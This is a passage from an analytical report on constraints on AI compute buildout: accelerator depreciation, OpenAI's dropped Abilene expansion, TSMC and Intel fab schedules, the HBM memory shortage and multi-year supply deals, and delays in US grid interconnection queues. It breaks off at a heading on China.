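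It is harder to say whether the next generation will do as well. Companies rented old chips in 2026 because they could not get enough Blackwell and Rubin chips. Some analysts also pointed to tight credit, which presumably leaves more companies renting chips they would otherwise have bought. Until new fabs and power plants are ready, shortages protect the value of chips that are already installed and powered, so an accelerator's useful life depends partly on how long those fabs and plants take to build. A chip bought at the top of the market in 2026 could have a much shorter useful life than an H100 if new supply arrives in 2028 or 2029.

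Old chips are still used for less demanding work. Ornn argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that open-weight models keep older accelerators useful because customers can run these models cheaply on rented hardware. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it gains from an active market in old chips. Cao and colleagues tested the idea by building a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for about $32,000 and running AI models on it for a year. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the cluster produced about three times as many tokens per second per dollar of chips as a new $600,000 system of eight B200s.

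Electricity costs can cancel the savings from using old chips. The researchers calculate that, on an average grid, old chips can emit about four times as much carbon per token as newer ones when running a small model, and more than 40 times as much when running the 70-billion-parameter one. They conclude that a cluster of old chips makes economic sense only where power is cheap.

In a data center with no spare power, keeping an old chip also means giving up the income a new one could earn with the same power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000. At September's rental prices, a kilowatt of H100s earned $4.69 an hour and a kilowatt of B200s $6.75, or 44% more. An operator with spare power would keep both. One that cannot get more power has a reason to replace H100s while they still work, unless a chip shortage makes the replacements too expensive or unavailable.

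The evidence suggests that six years is a reasonable estimate of how long a chip will earn revenue, and that three is too pessimistic for the generations sold so far. Spreading the cost equally over those years is harder to justify for chips bought late in a generation. Depreciation is also taking a growing share of revenue, whatever the schedule. At Amazon's cloud division, it rose from 11% of sales in early 2024 to 15% a year later and 19% in early 2026, according to Hudson Labs.

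### The expansion that OpenAI turned down

OpenAI's Stargate program, a series of very large data centers, began with a campus in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe built it, Oracle leased the eight buildings and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the campus's capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), of which 824 megawatts go to computing equipment. Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first building was running 16 months later.

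OpenAI and Oracle also discussed adding 600 megawatts at Abilene, but Bloomberg reported on March 6, 2026, that they had dropped the idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, which draws on Bloomberg, attributes the decision to a wait of at least a year for power. OpenAI preferred to buy Rubin chips for another site rather than more Blackwells for Abilene. Rubin produces tokens at about a tenth of Blackwell's cost, according to figures in Tom's Hardware.

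Other explanations circulated at the time. Financing talks had failed, and Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt and was spending more cash than it took in. Winter weather had also disrupted the liquid cooling and shut several buildings for days. The Information, a technology news site, called the power delay the "real reason".

The new chips cannot fully explain OpenAI's decision not to expand at Abilene. Companies order accelerators months before installing them, so OpenAI could have taken the extra space and filled it with Rubin chips when the power became available. The delay mattered because OpenAI could build elsewhere. Sachin Katti, who runs its computing expansion, said the company had considered expanding Abilene but decided to put the capacity at other sites, and it was developing more than half a dozen of them. An outage or a difficult lender would also have made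 Abilene less attractive, but no public evidence shows how much either affected the decision.

Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" on March 9. It pointed out that two buildings were operating and that it had completed the leasing for its agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW across several sites. Neither point contradicted Bloomberg's report, which was about an extra lease that the companies had never signed. A Bloomberg journalist replied that the larger agreement was on track but the expansion was not going ahead. Oracle then posted that Abilene "remains on schedule", again without mentioning the expansion.

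The original campus was finished a few months late, a modest delay for a project of this size. As of March, the last six buildings were due by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's satellite images from late July show four of them structurally complete, but they had not yet been confirmed as operating. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around the beginning of November.

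Crusoe had to find another tenant for the 600 megawatts. Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about taking the lease, reportedly to keep its rival AMD's chips from being installed beside its own. In March, Tom's Hardware found no confirmed deal between Meta and Crusoe.

The deposit is good evidence that the site had kept its value. Epoch AI puts the cost of the existing campus at $31.2 billion. The expansion would have been half the size, so at the same cost per megawatt it would have cost about $15.6 billion. Servers and network equipment make up about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, according to a filing reproduced by edgar.tools, and a similar share here would be more than $9 billion. This equipment was the part about to go out of date, but OpenAI gave up the site before the chips were in place, so only the plan became outdated. The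 land and the promised grid connection were as useful to the next tenant as to OpenAI. The buildings probably were too, although Rajgopal cautions that in data centers generally, new chips may need different power and cooling, and sometimes a different building.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described the same approach as deliberate policy in July. About two thirds of the company's capital spending that quarter went on short-lived equipment, mostly processors, which it can order late and stop ordering if demand weakens. She also called spending on land and buildings "quite flexible" because Microsoft can change the timing of much of the construction. This flexibility protects a company from buying the wrong chips, but it does less for a developer whose building is already up or a utility that has started on the power plant. Microsoft's customers also make short commitments, with its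 signed commercial contracts, which include software as well as computing, averaging 2.3 years, less than half the life of a server.

Oracle did not have that choice in the last two Abilene buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the campus uses Blackwell chips, so these buildings opened with them just as Rubin was due to ship, a position OpenAI avoided in the expansion. Tom's Hardware had judged that buying chips a generation behind made no commercial sense. Yet in late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Blackwell rents at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300. At those prices, a chip that is always rented brings in more than $80,000 a year before costs, and Cao and colleagues put the price of a B200, with its share of the surrounding system, at $75,000. Being a generation behind loses Oracle little money while every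 chip is scarce, but it will own these chips long after the scarcity ends.

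## Chip fabs in Arizona and Ohio, and the memory shortage

How long chips stay scarce depends largely on how fast their makers can open new fabs. Nvidia designs its accelerators but pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' chips, to produce them. Its main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes AMD's chips. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in April, chief executive C.C. Wei said a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. At its current pace, Nvidia will release three to five products in that time. On the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in July, Wei said the whole process takes five to seven years, including developing the manufacturing technology.

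### From an empty field to working chips

A fab makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, using machines so sensitive to vibration that builders look for sites away from highways, railways and airports. The site must also supply about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes use, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Permits for a large US fab can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by the president's science advisers, cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

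The building, or shell, accounts for 20 to 40% of the total cost. It surrounds a cleanroom, where filters keep dust off the wafers. Semiconductor Digest describes a 430,000-square-foot cleanroom with 2,000 machines, or tools, each needing about 50 connections for gases, chemicals, water and power. A tool that prints the finest patterns fills 40 freight containers, so fitting out a finished shell takes a long time. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and planned to install the tools that year, but it does not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

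Before a fab sells any chips, engineers run trial wafers through every step, and customers test the chips. The first Arizona fab began making these wafers in April 2024, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC stock rallies on upbeat Q3 earnings*, and reached volume production six to eight months later. After that, the fab has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many good chips it contains, so a good chip costs twice as much at a yield of 45% as at 90%.

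VerWey found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan averaged 584 days, South Korea 620, Taiwan 654, China 701 and the Americas 736. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. The US average for the 2010s covers only 22 fabs, so a few slow ones could have raised it considerably. Bigger fabs do not explain the gap, since the US built none in the largest size class, and Taiwan's fabs in that class averaged 731 days.

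Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, has newer figures that include permits and design. It estimates that a fab takes 38 months in the US and 34 in Europe, compared with about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American crews not building around the clock. The headline's doubled cost applies only to construction, because tools cost about the same everywhere. If construction is 20 to 40% of the total cost, doubling the construction cost makes the whole fab 20 to 40% more expensive.

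### Arizona and Ohio

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020, and Intel announced its Ohio project in January 2022. Both companies have changed their dates several times.

| Fab | Original start of production | Later targets | Outcome or latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Third quarter of 2027 |
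| Intel Ohio, fab 1 | 2025 | After the end of 2026 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Intel Ohio, fab 2 | 2025 | After the end of 2026 | 2032 |

TSMC first delayed its Arizona fab because of labor problems during construction, postponing production to 2025, and reached an agreement with the building unions in late 2023, according to Fortune (2024). TSMC reported in its 2024 annual report that volume production had begun in the fourth quarter of that year, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan. The fab therefore opened in the year TSMC had originally planned, although it is often cited as an example of American delay.

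TSMC then moved up the opening of its second Arizona fab because customers wanted more chips. The project page from NIST, the US standards agency, gave the opening date as 2028. In January 2026 TSMC changed it to the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed that to the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's report on that month's earnings call.

In Ohio, by contrast, Intel postponed its project, first from 2025 to late 2026. Sumability's *Intel Pushes Back $20 Billion Ohio Chip Plant Timeline to Late 2026* attributes this delay to slow payment of federal grants and weak demand for Intel's PC and server chips as customers shifted their spending to AI servers. In February 2025 Intel postponed the first fab again, to 2030 or 2031. Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025) puts that at least five years behind the original schedule. Intel's manufacturing chief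 told employees that production had to match "the needs of our business and broader market demand", according to the construction magazine ENR. Manufacturing Dive reports that Intel also wanted to finish the project in a "financially responsible manner".

The grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022 and which set aside about $39 billion for chip factories. The government finalized most of the large awards only in late 2024. Intel's award, worth up to $7.86 billion across four states, became final that November, 27 months after the signing. That wait may have contributed to Ohio's first postponement, but it cannot explain the second, much longer one, which Intel announced three months after the award was final. TSMC had started building in Arizona before the Act became law, and its first fab was entering volume production at about the time its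 award became final.

Accepting federal money could also slow construction. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* warned in 2022 that a CHIPS grant could trigger a federal environmental review that a privately funded fab would have avoided. Congress exempted many of the projects from this review in October 2024, more than two years after passing the CHIPS Act. Missing subsidies probably mattered more in Texas, where the market research firm TrendForce attributes a delay at Samsung's fab to them.

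Labor trouble therefore delayed the Arizona project by less than a year, and late grants explain at most part of Ohio's first postponement. Intel's weak sales and shortage of customers account for most of Ohio's delay of five or six years. A faster law would have brought the grants sooner, but Intel would still have been short of customers.

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned the unpaid part of Intel's grant, along with money from a defense program, into a stake of about 10% in the company. The deal also removed project milestones that Intel had to meet to receive the grant. The government can now profit if Intel recovers, but it has given up some of its leverage over when the Ohio fabs open.

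Intel's caution looks less fortunate in 2026, when customers cannot get enough advanced chips. WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reported in August that Intel's quarterly revenue had risen 25% in a year, while the first Ohio fab was still due by 2031. A fab that opened in 2026 would have entered a much better market than Intel expected. It would still have needed a competitive manufacturing process and customers willing to design chips for it. Wei says designing those chips takes two to three years.

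### How TSMC decides what to build

TSMC makes the same bet as Intel on a larger scale. It starts with its customers' forecasts but does not take them at face value. Wei said in July that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three chip designers each expect to win half of the same 100 orders, their honest forecasts add up to 150. Shortages can inflate the total further, because buyers who fear getting too little have a reason to ask for more than they need.

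TSMC therefore also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the hyperscalers, and makes its own estimate of the whole market. It checks that the data centers are being built, down to their locations and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. In January 2026, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Wei said the hyperscalers had assured TSMC that they had started arranging power five or six years earlier and that TSMC was the bottleneck. Two months later, news broke that OpenAI had turned down the Abilene expansion, where power was at least a year away. By October, TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect power supplies and data center sites in the US, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

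Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be a "big disaster". Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, including $14 billion for tools that the company depreciates over five years. Depreciation on the tools is then $2.8 billion a year, whether or not the fab has any work. If the fab runs at half capacity, the depreciation per wafer doubles. The foundry cannot return the tools if a customer drops a planned data center, which can happen within months.

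One chip going out of date is a smaller problem, because a fab is built for a manufacturing generation, or node, and can make any chip designed for it. TSMC's 3-nanometer node serves phones and cars as well as accelerators. TSMC can also move some tools between nodes, and is converting 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer work. The danger for TSMC is a fall in total demand, which is hard to forecast even a year ahead. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported the last of that year's four forecasts.

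| Earnings call | Forecast revenue growth in 2026 | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion |
| April | Above 30% | Toward the high end of $52–56 billion |
| July | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion |
| October | About 44% | $60–64 billion |

TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, so the October forecast implies about $17 billion more in 2026 sales than the January one. If the company can be that far off about a year already under way, its estimates for 2030 need wide margins of error. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but said he could not rule out a dip before then.

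TSMC's capital spending in 2026 will be about 50% higher than the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025, and around 60% of its total for the previous three years. In October, as Asian chip shares fell on doubts about AI financing, the company said it saw no sign of weakening demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it is also investing its own money based on this forecast.

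Even so, TSMC avoids committing to dates. In July it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule because the pace would depend on the market. The company also refused to forecast its spending for the next three years, although it had given a three-year forecast in 2021. It has bought extra land in Arizona, which costs little compared with tools and saves time later. TSMC thus keeps the value of waiting by paying early for the cheap, slow steps and putting off the expensive ones.

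TSMC can be careful because, unlike the utility in the opening section, it loses little from a shortage. Customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC have few alternatives, and Wei estimates that switching to another foundry takes about five years. Nvidia, the hyperscalers and their users therefore bear most of the losses from a shortage, while TSMC would bear most of the losses from a glut. Gas turbine makers are cautious for similar reasons. Competition could make TSMC less cautious, since a long shortage gives Intel and Samsung time to win customers, and Wei says he doesn't want to leave business to others.

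### Why memory ran short

Accelerators also need memory chips, which come from different companies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor.

DRAM has a long history of booms and busts. One maker's standard chips can usually replace another's, so a small shortage raises prices for everyone. When prices are high, all the makers expand at once, and their new fabs open together a few years later. If demand is 110 and supply is 100, three companies that each add 10 will turn a shortage of 10 into a surplus of 20, unless demand has also grown. Prices then collapse, but the makers keep their fabs running as long as sales cover materials, wages and power, because they have already paid for the tools. They cut new investment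 instead, which leads to the next shortage.

That is roughly what happened before the AI boom. When the pandemic surge in electronics sales ended, Samsung's chip division, SK Hynix and Micron all lost billions of dollars in 2023 and cut their spending. Demand for AI servers took off while the industry was still recovering. According to the brokerage platform Longport, the memory makers gave priority to HBM for Nvidia and AMD, which led consumer electronics companies to raise prices.

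HBM makes a memory shortage worse because, by Micron's estimate, it takes about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM to store the same amount of data. If a maker moves 10% of its wafers from standard DRAM to HBM, it loses 10% of its output and gets back only about a third of that as HBM. Its total memory output falls by almost 7%, even with every fab full. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how demand for HBM has caused shortages in other industries.

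Memory makers expect a long shortage. Samsung told investors in July 2026 that it would be worse in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron expects it to outlast 2027 and blames limits on new manufacturing capacity as well as AI demand (Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds memory modules, expects the worst to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will catch up before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory makers gain when customers believe such forecasts and order early.

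But construction schedules make the forecasts plausible. In late 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027 and supply from its first New York fab in 2030. Samsung also planned to open its next large production line, at Pyeongtaek, South Korea, in 2028. A fab that makes its first wafers in mid-2027 will not add much to world supply until 2028.

### Five-year promises

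Memory makers are using the shortage to pass some of the risk to their customers. Samsung has signed five-year supply agreements with five large data center customers and in July was close to signing five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). It is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts. Micron has customer agreements worth $100 billion. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) puts the usual term across the industry at three to five years.

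Binding terms matter because older long-term agreements in the memory business often set a volume but left the price open, and buyers renegotiated when the market fell. A prepayment protects the maker better than a promise, because the maker already has the money if the customer fails or changes its plans. Nvidia, for example, has reported prepayments to its suppliers for future capacity since the chip shortage of 2021.

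A five-year contract still covers only a small part of a new fab's life. Suppose a maker signs one in mid-2026 and starts building the same day. At the speeds Wei gives for TSMC, the fab opens between mid-2028 and mid-2029 and reaches full output between mid-2029 and mid-2031. The contract ends in mid-2031, so it covers at most two years of full production and possibly none. It mainly guarantees sales from existing fabs, which gives the maker cash to build with but doesn't guarantee demand for the new fab's output in 2032.

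Customers take on a risk too. A hyperscaler that signed in 2026 has promised to buy memory until 2031, through about five generations of accelerators. If AI demand falls, the company will be paying for memory it doesn't need, perhaps at prices agreed during a shortage.

Buyers without contracts are in a worse position. If supply is 100 units and demand is 110, the market is about 9% short. But if contract customers receive the full 70 they want, everyone else wants 40 and gets 30, a shortfall of 25%. Makers of phones, PCs and cars therefore bear much of the shortage that AI caused. They may benefit later, since Howell warns that the present investment could end in overcapacity. That would lower prices, and buyers without contracts would be free to buy at those prices.

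### What happens to an old fab

An overbuilt fab need not be a lasting loss, since one built for AI accelerators in 2028 could be making chips for cars in the 2040s. Once a foundry has fully depreciated its tools, the accounting cost of each wafer falls sharply, and TSMC's finance chief says gross margins at that stage are "generally very high". In the second quarter of 2026, nodes older than 7 nanometers still brought in 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue. The company is also adding capacity for older kinds of chips, with image sensors in Japan and automotive and industrial chips in Germany.

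But Wei describes demand for older chips as "not that strong" outside a few specialties, such as image sensors and power management. Chinese chipmakers also have a strong reason to expand in this market, because US export controls keep them from buying the most advanced tools. TSMC is winding down two of its oldest fabs, which use small wafers, and will reuse the buildings to support advanced production.

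Memory makers have less of a second market to fall back on. Newer DRAM generations store more data per wafer, so a fab that keeps its old tools has higher costs than its rivals for a product that buyers treat as interchangeable. Its owner usually has to keep buying new tools to compete.

TSMC is building 13 advanced chipmaking and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. If AI demand fell in 2030, many of them would need other work at the same time, and carmakers could not use all that capacity at good prices. Old fabs are profitable partly because their early customers paid for the tools. A fab that stood half empty for its first five years would still have to recover those costs by selling cheaper chips.

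## The queue to connect power plants to the US grid

New fabs can end a chip shortage, but the chips also need electricity. In the US, a new power plant cannot supply the grid until a grid operator has studied its effects and agreed to connect it. The projects waiting for approval, including large batteries, make up the interconnection queue. At the end of 2025 the queue held 2,061 GW, 1.5 times the capacity of all the large power plants and batteries then operating in the country, according to ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026). Developers will never build most of it. The median plant that opened in 2025 had applied 5.1 years earlier, around the time OpenAI released GPT-3.

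### From request to operation

Regional operators run the queue in much of the country. The largest include PJM (all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois), MISO (the Midwest and part of the South), SPP (the Great Plains) and ERCOT (most of Texas). Elsewhere, the local utility runs it.

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A developer submits a request that gives the plant's size and where it would connect to the grid. Engineers then simulate the grid with the plant running. If equipment would overload, they identify upgrades that would prevent this, such as a heavier line or a larger transformer, and the grid operator assigns the cost to the developer. A more detailed study refines the design and the price. If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the operating terms and who pays for what.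 Construction and testing follow before the plant starts operating. The process dates from 2003, and Seel (2025), in *Queued Up*, points out that it was designed for fewer, larger plants.

A developer learns the price of connecting only after applying, and that price often decides whether the plant gets built. *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?*, by Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, examined projects that had requested firm service, which requires a grid that can carry their full output even under strain. The median upgrade cost was $235 per kilowatt for projects that later withdrew and $34 for the others. Recent costs are higher, with a median of $375 per kilowatt in SPP's 2024 study group, according to ACORE. For comparison, an entire solar plant costs about $1,600 per kilowatt.

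Operators traditionally studied projects one at a time, in the order they applied, so each study depended on the ones before it. Suppose a line can carry another 150 MW, and developers A, B and C each apply to connect a 100 MW plant. A's plant fits. B's would overload the line, so the operator assigns B a $30 million upgrade that adds 200 MW of capacity. When the operator studies C's plant, it assumes B's upgrade will be built, so C owes nothing. B then sees that its bill comes to $300 per kilowatt and withdraws.

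C's study is now wrong, because A and C together need 200 MW on a line with room for 150. The operator has to study C again, and C gets the $30 million bill that B refused to pay. If C leaves too, the next project in line has the same problem. Late withdrawals are especially disruptive because more studies depend on the project by then. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues could determine, more than a third came during the last study or at the agreement stage.

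### Why the queue is a poor forecast

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory keeps the standard count of the queue. Its July 2026 update covers the seven regional operators and 50 other grid areas, which together have about 98% of installed US generating capacity. According to the American Public Power Association's report on the update, the queue shrank from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW at the end of 2025. The median time from request to signed agreement was well over three years for agreements signed in 2025, and the median time from request to opening was over five years, although only some regions publish the dates needed to calculate these figures.

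Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn and the rest was still pending. Developers withdraw over 40% of projects even after signing a connection agreement, as they may still lack a permit, a loan or a buyer for their power. Rand and colleagues found that the median time from agreement to operation had grown from 19 months for plants finished in 2015 to 35 months for those finished in 2024.

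One reason most requests fail is that developers apply to find out what a connection would cost. A developer that doesn't know where the grid has room can request several sites, wait to learn the cost of each and keep the cheapest. ACORE quotes two commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, describing this as taking "shots in the dark". Each place in the queue is an option to build, like those described in the opening section. It is cheap for the developer partly because other projects pay for the restudies when the developer withdraws.

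The size of the queue also depends on when operators accept requests. PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026). PJM had stopped taking new requests while it worked through its backlog. When it reopened, more than 200 GW of new projects qualified for study. Neither change is much help in predicting how many power plants the region will have in 2030.

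Developers' planned start dates are also unreliable. They had listed nearly 600 GW to start up in 2026, but in *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, the data firm Enverus counted only 95 GW under construction. A more useful number is the 536 GW in Berkeley Lab's count that had a signed or draft interconnection agreement. If withdrawals continue at past rates, at most about 320 GW of that will open, over several years.

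### Order 2023

FERC tried to fix the process in July 2023 with Order 2023. Operators must now study projects in groups and divide the upgrade costs among the members. In the example above, A, B and C would split the $30 million and each pay $100 per kilowatt. If B left, the cost to A and C would rise to $150 per kilowatt each, but neither would suddenly owe the full $30 million.

The order also requires developers to pay larger deposits, show that they control 90% of the site when they apply, and pay withdrawal penalties that rise as the studies advance. Grid operators must pay penalties for late studies, whereas the old rules required only "reasonable efforts" to finish on time.

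Putting this into practice has been slow. Operators had to file their plans by the spring of 2024, but in July 2026 PJM, MISO and New York's operator still had no final approved rules. PJM was carrying out its own similar reform, which FERC had approved in November 2022, and the first application window under it closed in April 2026. A developer that wanted to start a new project in PJM in 2023 therefore waited about three years for the improved queue to open.

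The queue shows some signs of improvement. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that projects withdrawn in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Developers are giving up sooner, as FERC intended, which leaves less time for other projects' studies to come to depend on the withdrawn projects. MISO, SPP and California's grid operator each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025. ERCOT did too, although FERC does not regulate it, so FERC's order cannot be the only cause of these records.

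The evidence that the reforms have sped up connections is weaker. Plants that opened in early 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi. But most of them applied long before Order 2023, and a shift toward quicker types of project, such as batteries, could also explain the drop. In *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) reviewed all seven regional operators and found no strong evidence yet that connections had become faster. They also note that most regions had adopted group studies before the order took effect. So far the reforms have mostly removed weak projects from the queue, and it will take until about 2030 to learn whether the remaining ones get built sooner.

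Campbell and colleagues think it would help to make a more basic change and tell developers the price before they apply. SPP won approval for such a system in March 2026. It will plan new lines in advance and charge each project a standard fee per megawatt, plus the cost of local work. Developers would have less reason to apply just to learn the price. But whoever pays for the planned lines would take on the risk that too few plants will use them.

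### Fast tracks

Three grid operators decided they could not wait for the reformed queue, so they let selected projects go ahead of it. ACORE collected the results as of mid-2026.

| Program | Accepted or under study | Main type, by capacity | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's Reliability Resource Initiative | 51 projects, 11.8 GW | 70% gas | 10 of the 51, almost 4 GW |
| MISO's Expedited Resource Addition Study | 61 projects, about 32 GW | 70% gas | 11 others, 8 GW |
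| SPP's Expedited Resource Adequacy Study | 13 GW | 72% thermal | Not given |

Fast tracks change which projects get the remaining room on the grid, but they don't add any. PJM scored applicants mainly on how much dependable capacity they offered, which favors gas over wind and solar. MISO and SPP require a utility or similar supplier to back each project, and independent developers complain that this lets utilities favor their own plants. ACORE represents the clean energy industry, so its criticism of these programs is unsurprising, but the withdrawals from PJM's program support part of it. High connection costs were the main reason for withdrawing, and nine of the ten projects faced bills of about $90 million or more.

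PJM's program also shortens only one part of the process of bringing a plant online. FERC approved it in February 2025, and PJM expects to finish studying the remaining 41 projects at the end of 2026. PJM estimates that a new gas plant then takes at least four years, even if its developer can get a turbine. ACORE points out that developers can build solar, wind and battery projects within two years. PJM's choice makes more sense as a way to supply power on winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing, than as a way to add capacity quickly.

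### The tax credits that ended early

The mix of projects has changed as fast as the rules. The table combines Berkeley Lab's last two annual counts with the waiting times that ACORE reports.

| | In the queue at the end of 2025 | Change in 2024 | Change in 2025 | Median time from request to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 253 GW | +72% | +86% | 3.4 years |
| Solar | 773 GW | −12% | −19% | 5.9 years |
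| Storage | 749 GW | −13% | −16% | 3.6 years (batteries) |
| Wind | 220 GW | −26% | −19% | 7.1 years |

S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge as Renewables' Share Declines* (2026) attributes the growth of gas mainly to data centers, and the decline of renewables partly to a budget law that Congress passed in July 2025. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 had promised tax credits, typically worth 30% of a solar plant's cost, for new wind and solar plants into the 2030s. Under the 2025 law, a wind or solar plant qualifies only if its construction began by July 4, 2026, or it is operating by the end of 2027.

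The original promise lasted just under three years, less than the median wait for an interconnection agreement. A solar developer that applied in August 2022 and waited the typical time would sign its agreement in late 2025 or 2026, with only months left to begin construction, and its plant would open in mid-2028. A developer that applied in 2024 would still be in the queue when the deadline passed. It could start building before it had an agreement, but it wouldn't know what the connection would cost. Both would have spent money on land and studies, relying on a law that Congress changed before they could use it.

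The law probably deepened a decline that stricter queue rules and high upgrade costs had already started, but no available figure separates the causes. Withdrawals rose from 283 GW in the first half of 2025 to 450 GW in the second, after the law passed. But according to Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)*, large study groups in MISO and SPP also reached decision points late that year. Many projects leave at those points regardless of the law. Solar, storage and wind had also all declined in 2024, when the credits looked safe. Storage still fell by 16% under the new law, even though it kept its credit, with limits on Chinese components.

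The growth in gas requests, like the rest of the queue, is an uncertain guide to what will be built. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, developers planned to open only 6.3 GW of gas plants in 2026. That is 2.5% of the gas capacity waiting in the queue. Gas projects have a better completion record than solar projects, but only 17% of the gas capacity requested between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

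### Texas connects first

Texas is the best evidence that much of the delay is avoidable. Norris and colleagues found a median of 47 months from request to operation in ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, compared with 74 months for firm service elsewhere. Under ERCOT's "connect and manage" approach, a new plant doesn't have to pay for upgrades deep in the network. When a line fills up, ERCOT has some of the plants that feed it reduce their output (curtailment).

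In the earlier example, A and C could both connect to the line with room for 150 MW, and ERCOT would cut their combined output by 50 MW whenever both ran at full power. If that happened in 10% of hours and power sold for $30 a megawatt-hour, the lost sales would come to about $1.3 million a year, and the $30 million upgrade would take 23 years to pay for itself. If it happened in 40% of hours, the upgrade would pay for itself in under six years. ERCOT can see how often it has to cut output before anyone commits to equipment that lasts 40 years, whereas operators elsewhere have to decide based on a simulation of plants that may never be built.

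Since 2003, developers in other regions have had a similar option called "energy-only" service, which gives up guaranteed delivery and usually the right to sell capacity. Norris and colleagues found that these projects took a median of 72 months to reach operation, almost the same as for firm service, even though energy-only service should be quicker. Operators often still charge these projects for upgrades that curtailment could make unnecessary. In the mid-2000s about 80% of energy-only requests owed nothing for network upgrades, but by 2022 only about 10% did. When an upgrade was necessary, it cost about as much as under firm service.

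The gap of about two years between Texas and energy-only projects elsewhere probably overstates what a rule change could achieve. Campbell and colleagues attribute part of Texas's speed to easier permits, and few energy-only projects outside Texas had complete enough dates to include. The time to an agreement is better evidence, because it covers more projects and excludes construction. It stayed at about 19 months in ERCOT, but more than doubled outside Texas after 2009, to about 40 months. Still, the median plant in Texas takes 47 months, so changing the study rules would leave power plants far behind the pace of AI chips.

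Texas added about 43 GW of generation between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, a grid twice as big, added 18 GW, according to a Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee summary of a bill that would extend a similar service to other regions. Plants connect faster in Texas, but their developers then risk having to throw away power they could have sold. Campbell and colleagues name expected congestion as the biggest reason projects withdraw there. The state has approved more than $30 billion of high-voltage lines, paid for by electricity customers and built mainly to serve large new customers, which should relieve some of the congestion in West Texas. Since January 2026, new plants have had to cover their own connection costs above an allowance of $14 million or $20 million, depending on the voltage.

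### China's pace

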